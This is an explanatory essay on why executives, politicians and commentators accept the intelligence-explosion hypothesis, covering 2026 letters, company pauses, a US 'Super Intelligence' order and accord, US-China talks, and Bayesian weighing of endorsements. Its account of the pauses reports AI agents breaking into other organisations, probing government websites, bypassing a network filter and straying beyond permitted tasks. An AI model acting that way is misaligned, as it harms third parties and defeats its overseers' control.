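Months earlier, in July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia had signed an open letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". According to Shivam, they asked governments to develop ways of slowing frontier AI in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could follow. They did not ask governments to use them yet. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", even if the companies agree that somebody should.

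The letter is about an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because it concerns automated research that compounds. But the signatories wrote of the explosion as something that might happen. To sign, they had to think it likely enough to prepare for, so a researcher who put the chance at 10% could have signed in good faith.

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these, which it could do without waiting for competitors. Altman promised to match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied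 that the industry did not need to slow down together.

Amodei's statement comes closest of all the executives' to asserting that the feedback loop has begun. Anthropic reported in the same month that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. The two statements are compatible, because a feedback loop can exist but be too weak to cause runaway progress.

The companies stopped some work in 2026, but the reasons they gave were more immediate than fear of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training on 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026)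 that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks.

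The pauses are weak evidence of what company leaders believe about runaway progress, because even a company that considered an intelligence explosion impossible would have to stop agents that break into other people's computers. The pauses do give Marcus some support, because they show that companies could halt the work when they chose to.

### The White House renames AI

Donald Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in their reports, letters and policy papers.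 Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order and explains that Trump wanted to improve the technology's public image.

The order's one large claim is that today's leading systems "increasingly represent" a new era, but its definition of "Super Intelligence" does not support this. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* shows that the term covers exactly the systems that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence, namely machine-based ones that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition includes spam filters and does not mention machines that surpass people or design better machines. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, which could turn out narrower.

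The new usage has already caused confusion. Common Dreams had to explain that Wang did not mean Trump's term for ordinary AI when he wrote that superintelligence was arriving. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, calls Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, an "SI platform" in *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

On the day he signed the order, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

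Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four commitments. Each company should have internal controls that watch for dangerous abilities and prevent its systems from hacking by accident. It should also have a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who tests them, and an independent board committee that receives the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law.

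The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, the term "Super Intelligence" appears only in the accord's title. The four commitments deal with the kind of accident that happened over the summer. None commits a company to reporting how much of its research AI systems carry out, which Chan and colleagues had wanted governments to find out first.

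The US government's official policy was already to press ahead. Trump declared in a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that "we refuse to stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation, though he also asked companies to let the government evaluate new models before their wider release. In September he repeated that he would never stifle AI. These statements don't show whether he expects an intelligence explosion, because he could, like the officers Chalmers met at West Point, take the possibility seriously and still oppose a ban for fear of a rival.

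### One dialogue with two names

The rival is China, and the two governments agreed in late September to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's announcement that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. By the American account, Trump and Xi Jinping had both agreed to use the term. China's own statement of 26 September calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) also attributes the "Super Intelligence" name to Washington. Beijing said it valued the American choice of words but did not adopt it.

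The agreement provides for a continuing discussion of the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel through which either government can warn the other about a serious incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House text, notes that the text doesn't specify when the channel will open, which incidents would justify a warning, or what information each side would share.

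Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for the hotline would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Before the hotline could work, he said, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Existing AI systems already pose these dangers, so both governments could want a hotline even if neither believed in the Singularity.

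In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The tests could be relevant to an intelligence explosion if they covered a model's ability to do AI research, but Bessent did not say they would. The agreement does not limit how quickly either country may develop AI.

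## How the acceptance has been interpreted

Commentators have interpreted powerful people's acceptance of the Singularity hypothesis in at least five ways: as evidence from people who see the systems first, as salesmanship, as a new form of religious faith, as an ideology that serves the technology industry, or as an expectation that helps bring about what it predicts. More than one interpretation can be true of the same person. An executive might sincerely believe in an intelligence explosion, raise money by saying so, and spend the money trying to make it happen.

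### What insiders can see

AI companies use their models before anyone else does. OpenAI's 722 mathematical papers, for example, came from a model it had not released. People who work with such systems may expect runaway progress simply because they know things that outsiders don't. Company researchers explained the academics' doubts to Field and colleagues in much the same way.

Geoffrey Hinton is a better source here than a serving executive. He left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and he had less to gain from exaggerating AI's abilities.

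The insiders' advantage is limited, however. Someone at a company would see rapid progress every month whether the returns to research, r, were 0.8 or 1.2, but the loop could run away only if r were 1.2.

Seniority may not make a person's confidence more reliable. In a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers who produced the accuracy figures were less certain of them than the managers and officers who relied on them. The engineers knew how many assumptions had gone into the figures. If AI companies are similar, their chief executives will sound more confident than the researchers who run the experiments.

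Insiders can also contradict one another when their interests differ. *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025) describes how Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared Moore's law over in 2022 while presenting new graphics chips. A few days later, the head of Intel said the law was still in force while presenting new chips of his own. Nvidia sold chips that gain speed by doing many calculations in parallel, so it benefited if people thought ordinary chips had stopped improving. Intel needed investors to believe it could keep shrinking transistors. Both men knew the industry extremely well, but an outsider could have predicted what each would say from what his company sold.

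### Selling the Singularity

Investors will pay a high price for an unprofitable company if they think it may own the last great invention. Researchers may join it because they want to take part in the work, and a government may hesitate to regulate it for fear that a rival country will produce the invention first. The company's executives therefore have several reasons to say that the Singularity is near, whether or not they believe it.

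Marcus thinks outlandish claims are "practically in the job description" of a modern chief executive, and he also blames journalists who report them as news. One of his examples is Elon Musk, who wrongly predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025. Musk has made similar remarks about the Singularity for years, so we can learn almost nothing about 2026 from his making another one that year.

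This explanation does not easily account for the warnings that the same executives issue. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the same month, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Tobacco companies, by contrast, spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer. A company that wanted only customers and lenient treatment would seem to have little reason to warn of extinction or ask for licensing.

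Critics answer that such warnings can also serve as advertising. Prévost (2024), in *Les prophètes de l'IA*, argues that AI start-ups attract investors by predicting the imminent end of the world, brought about by a machine intelligent enough to save humanity or destroy it. A product that might end civilisation must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. Leroux and Larivée borrow the image of the arsonist firefighter from the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia to describe people who warn about the technology while putting enormous sums into it. They suspect that the warnings protect reputations, since an executive who predicted a disaster looks more respectable if it happens. A licensing system could also help large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that smaller rivals can't.

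These motives are plausible, but if optimism and pessimism both count as advertising, nothing an executive says could count against the theory. It is more useful to ask what someone gives up by making a statement or acting on it. People who sign a declaration give up almost nothing. Withholding a finished model costs revenue, although the companies that did so in 2026 had more immediate reasons than fear of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic also gave up a chance to impress investors when it reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

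Beliefs that predate the business are also hard to explain as salesmanship. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. His motives may have changed since, but he did not invent the danger to sell an existing product.

### Faith and the Rapture

Jaron Lanier mocked his colleagues by writing that books about the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops (quoted in Geraci, 2010, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*). Some evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will take believers up to heaven before the world's final troubles.

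In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci systematically compared popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. He identified three elements of that belief and found all of them in the books: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so that they can live in it.

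| Element | Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
| New world | A kingdom of God without evil | A virtual world, and in the end an intelligent universe |
| Transformation | Glorified bodies that live for ever | Minds uploaded into machines |
| Reason for certainty | God's plan | The evolution of technology |

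Kurzweil invites some of the religious interpretation. Geraci notes that Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote that people need a new religion, and credits him for saying so openly.

Geraci also collected evidence that the idea was influential. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book of this kind. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first summer course. A committee of the US Congress discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research, helped found a group that hoped to upload minds.

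The official's membership is better evidence of belief than anything NASA did, although Geraci also counted the school's location on NASA's campus as proof of influence. He found less enthusiasm among working roboticists. When he visited Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

Geraci then compared the West with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in made objects as well as natural ones, and Shinto priests sometimes held rituals when factories installed their first robots. Japanese writers could therefore treat robots as companions in ordinary life, without promising an escape from the body. If Geraci is right, American religion partly explains the Singularity's popularity in the United States. The Chinese scepticism that a professor described to Field and colleagues would fit this account. But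 their interviewees reported similar doubts in Germany and Britain, which share America's Christian heritage, so religion can't be the whole explanation.

In *Software Immortals*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2012) gives the name "techno-supernaturalists" to people who expect technology to provide the resurrection and eternal life that religions promise. In their theory, a person is a pattern of information, so a computer that runs the pattern of a dead woman's brain brings her back. Proudfoot asks what happens if there are two copies. If having the same pattern makes someone the same person, the woman is the same person as each copy. The two copies must then be the same person as each other, even if one lives on the internet and the other in a robot near a distant star.

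Kurzweil accepts part of this objection. He has written that a copy of him made while he was still alive would not be him, but that his philosophy "remains based on patternism" despite such dilemmas. Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false to one's understanding. She suggests that the Singularity hypothesis works as therapy for the fear of death. The psychologists she cites argue that people manage this fear by believing in immortality and in powerful beings who protect them.

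Religious language has since spread well beyond Kurzweil. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, reported for the Associated Press that talk about technology was sounding increasingly religious. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's analysis to the current promise that technology will repair a broken world and free the mind from the body. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) cites a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, with its repeated "we believe", as an example of a creed. It also observes that the men who announce an age of intelligence often leave the meaning of "intelligence" unclear.

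### Why the origin of a belief does not refute it

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler's belief that God had designed the heavens according to geometry led him to a mistaken theory that spaced the planets by fitting regular solids inside one another. The same belief sustained the long search that led to his correct laws of planetary motion. Astronomers could tell which ideas were correct only by observing the planets. Proudfoot avoids the fallacy by stating in a footnote that her psychological explanation does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis. Geraci likewise wrote about the social effects of these beliefs whether or not the predictions are accurate.

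The comparison with religion also fits some versions of the hypothesis much better than others. Uploaded minds and the resurrection of the dead are central to Geraci's definition, but Good's argument doesn't depend on either, and neither do Solomonoff's equations for the growth of a research community. The researchers who warned in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity did not promise eternal life, and their argument does not depend on Kurzweil's theory of personal identity.

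The origin of a belief matters when someone uses the belief as evidence. If a man expects the Singularity because he is afraid of dying, he would probably expect it whether or not the technical case was good, so his opinion is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. The same applies to a professor who rejects the hypothesis because her colleagues would laugh at her for accepting it. In both cases, the listener should ignore the opinion and look at the arguments.

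### Ideology and power

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who has chaired the ethics committee of France's national research organisation, asks who benefits from the idea of the Singularity. *Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017) presents it as a myth. In an interview with La Réserve Magazine, *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he says he does not expect machines to seize power suddenly, and he sees in the idea the ancient story of a creature that turns against its maker. He takes seriously the political danger that digital companies can act almost anywhere without having to account for what they do, while democratic states have territories and rules.

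Ganascia told the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin that the largest digital companies are trying to take over basic functions of the state, including security, finance, justice and defence. In his view, the story of machines taking power helps these companies by distracting people from the power they are taking themselves. The story also makes the future sound inevitable, while Ganascia insists that people remain free to decide what to do with the technology.

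Ganascia tells the newspaper that the technology giants are rivals, not a coalition, which is a reason to doubt any simple version of this argument. Rivals are unlikely to be carrying out a shared plan, though they could still end up telling the same story because they compete for the same investors and staff. Evidence that companies are gaining power also does not establish that they promote the Singularity for that purpose. The White House accord of September 2026 left the companies to police themselves, which supports Ganascia's worry about accountability. But its commitments deal with hacking and audits, so it is poor evidence that the Singularity story led to this arrangement.

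Other critics think the vocabulary partly explains the acceptance. La Vie des idées (2025) objects that words such as "intelligence", "learning" and "agency" make machines sound like people, and calls transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, the main ideology of Silicon Valley. Its evidence includes Kurzweil's job at Google, but Google had ordinary reasons to employ him. Leroux and Larivée complain that the word "singularity" makes an idea from science fiction look scientific. Lanier similarly argues that people can make a computer seem clever by lowering their own standards. He thought bankers had done this before the 2008 financial crisis, when they trusted supposedly intelligent software to judge the risk of bad loans.

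The broadest account comes from Gebru, an AI researcher, and Torres, a philosopher. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The last three are movements concerned with clear reasoning, doing the most good, and the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence and that their values descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They believe that racism and other prejudices survive in the AI industry as a result, and that companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, mocks executives who promise utopia at a price that Altman put at seven trillion dollars.

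These movements are connected. Yudkowsky argued about the Singularity on the Extropians' mailing list before he helped build the rationalist community. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

Critics replied that the acronym groups together people who disagree. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who support a left-wing form of transhumanism, compared the grouping to a conspiracy theory in 2023. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that it treats separate philosophies as a single movement. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, while Andreessen wants companies to develop AI faster, so being included does not predict what someone wants to do about AI.

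Using the argument from eugenics to dismiss the intelligence explosion also comes close to the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed statistical correlation, which researchers of every political opinion now use. A link to eugenics is a good reason to check for inherited prejudice, but it does not affect how quickly AI research runs into diminishing returns.

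Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that does not depend on history. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can write safety tests for a known job. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, highlights their objection to a system whose applications are "undefined". This is a reason not to build a general system, but it does not rule out that such a system could improve itself.

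The philosopher Luciano Floridi criticised both sides in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He called the believers a church of "Singularitarians" and those who deny that machines could ever think a rival church of "AItheists". In his view, machines succeed at tasks without being intelligent, and people help them by redesigning the surroundings to suit them, so the debate about whether computers will truly think distracts from present problems. This is a fair criticism of arguments about machine consciousness, but Good's loop could still run if a machine could design better machines without real intelligence, and the results might be just as disruptive.

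### Forecasts that organise the work

An expectation can also change the future it describes. The standard example is a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which leads customers to withdraw their money and so causes the failure. Harro van Lente and other sociologists who study expectations in science have described a similar process for new technologies. Researchers promise that something is possible, funders and companies plan on that basis, and the promise soon becomes a requirement that the researchers must meet. Anyone who ignores the promise risks falling behind. In a 2006 review, Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues described how expectations guide work, make it seem legitimate and attract investment.

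Moore's law is their field's favourite example. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and ten years later he forecast that it would double every two years instead. From the 1990s, the industry published a shared roadmap that listed the improvements needed to keep up that pace. A company that made chip-printing machines could work towards the date when chip designers would need them, and the designers could plan for machines that did not yet exist. Each company also assumed that its competitors would keep to the schedule. Moore later described the law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

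The trend continued partly because people were working to meet the forecast, which weakens Kurzweil's use of the curve as a law of nature. If companies had stopped believing the forecast, they might not have paid for the ever larger research teams needed to meet it.

AI companies are in a similar position. Each expects its rivals to automate research, so each tries to do so first, and investors who share the expectation pay for the chips. Powerful people's acceptance of the hypothesis then helps cause fast progress, so it matters even if they have no special knowledge.

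Belief in a technology doesn't guarantee its success, though. According to Leroux and Larivée, the European Union put about a billion dollars into the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer, and more than a hundred researchers objected to its aims and management. The project ended in 2023 without producing the simulation. Geraci reports that American spending on nanotechnology doubled after Kurzweil and others made the case for it to Congress. The microscopic robots that Kurzweil expected to repair bodies and scan brains have not arrived. Marcus describes employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and later rehired them. They too had acted before the machines could do the jobs.

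Belief can increase the amount of AI research but not r, the returns to that research. If enthusiastic investors pay for a doubling of all the research done so far, software efficiency rises 1.7-fold with r at 0.8 and 2.3-fold with r at 1.2. Companies make progress in both cases, and they may reach automated research years earlier, but the loop would still slow down if r were below 1.

Expectations can also defeat themselves. If governments believed the warnings and restricted automated research, the forecast might fail because people had accepted it.

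### How much an endorsement is worth

Bayes's rule gives a way to weigh an endorsement without deciding whether the speaker is sincere. Let p be the probability that a listener gives the hypothesis beforehand, a the chance that this person would endorse it if it were true, and b the chance that the person would endorse it if it were false. Afterwards, the probability should be

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

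Suppose a listener gives the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true, and a company head would announce an intelligence explosion with probability 0.9 if one were coming and 0.6 if not. Out of 100 such situations, the hypothesis is true in 20, and the company head makes the announcement in 18 of them. It is false in the other 80, and he makes the announcement in 48 of them. He is right in 18 of the 66 cases where he makes the announcement, so the listener should raise the estimate from 20% to about 27%.

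Suppose a well-known sceptic would change her mind with probability 0.3 if the hypothesis were true and 0.05 if it were false. She would then endorse it in 6 of the 20 true cases and 4 of the 80 false ones, so her endorsement raises the listener's probability that it is true to 60%. She is less likely than the company head to endorse a true hypothesis, but her endorsement is much stronger evidence because she so rarely endorses a false one. All these figures are invented to show the method.

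| What the listener learns | Chance if true | Chance if false | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company head makes the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The company head does not make it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| The sceptic changes her mind | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% |
| The sceptic does not | 0.7 | 0.95 | 16% |
| A believer who would speak either way makes the claim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

The second row covers a person with strong reasons to make a claim, whose silence is more informative than his words. The last row shows why the genetic fallacy is an error. If someone would believe a claim regardless of the evidence, his belief neither raises nor lowers its probability. NASA's lease belongs close to this row, since Ames would probably have rented out the space whatever its staff thought about machine intelligence.

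Applying the rule to real people requires care about what they endorsed. Hofstadter changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people, and Horvitz changed his advice more clearly than his forecast, so neither change justifies a listener in raising the probability of an intelligence explosion from 20% to 60%. The executives who announced the Singularity in 2026 mostly meant rapid change, which they could observe whether or not machines were about to take over the design work.

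Newspapers also choose which sceptics the public hears about. Suppose there are twenty sceptics who decide independently, each with the probabilities in the table. The chance that at least one will convert is 64% if the hypothesis is false and nearly 100% if it is true. A reader who learns only that at least one has converted should therefore raise her probability for the hypothesis from 20% to 28%, about the same change as if she had heard from a company head. If she then learns that the other nineteen kept their views, her probability should fall below 1%. Hinton's change of mind is famous, but a fair count would also include Yann LeCun and everyone else who did not follow him.

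### Endorsements from people who share sources

Endorsements count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a listener starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) that the claim is true, and each independent endorsement multiplies those odds by 1.5. If five company heads each reached their opinion independently, her odds should rise to about 7.6 to 4 (65%). If all five are repeating the same results, only the first endorsement should count, which puts her at 27%.

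Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that once one company head has endorsed the hypothesis, a second will do the same with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false, because he doesn't want to look less ambitious than his rival. The second endorsement then raises the listener's probability that the hypothesis is true from 27% to only about 28%.

People who endorse the Singularity hypothesis have many influences in common. Company staff take their opinions with them when they change employers. Many endorsers have read the same authors, from Good and Vinge to Bostrom, and they watch the same charts of time horizons. The 22 signatories of the September 2026 paper relied largely on one small set of estimates of r, and two of them had produced earlier estimates. Their agreement is good evidence that informed people find the argument worth taking seriously, but it does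 not amount to 22 separate measurements, because an error in the shared estimates would affect all the signatories' conclusions.

Agreement among sceptics is also weak evidence when they repeat one another. The members of the 2009 AAAI panel had worked through the same decades of slow progress and had the same blind spot, so the judgement of twenty-five experts was not much more reliable than that of a few.

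An endorsement adds most when it rests on evidence that earlier endorsers did not have. If a second company ran its own experiment with more artificial researchers and no extra chips, its result would be almost entirely new evidence, even if its chief executive had said the same things as everyone else.
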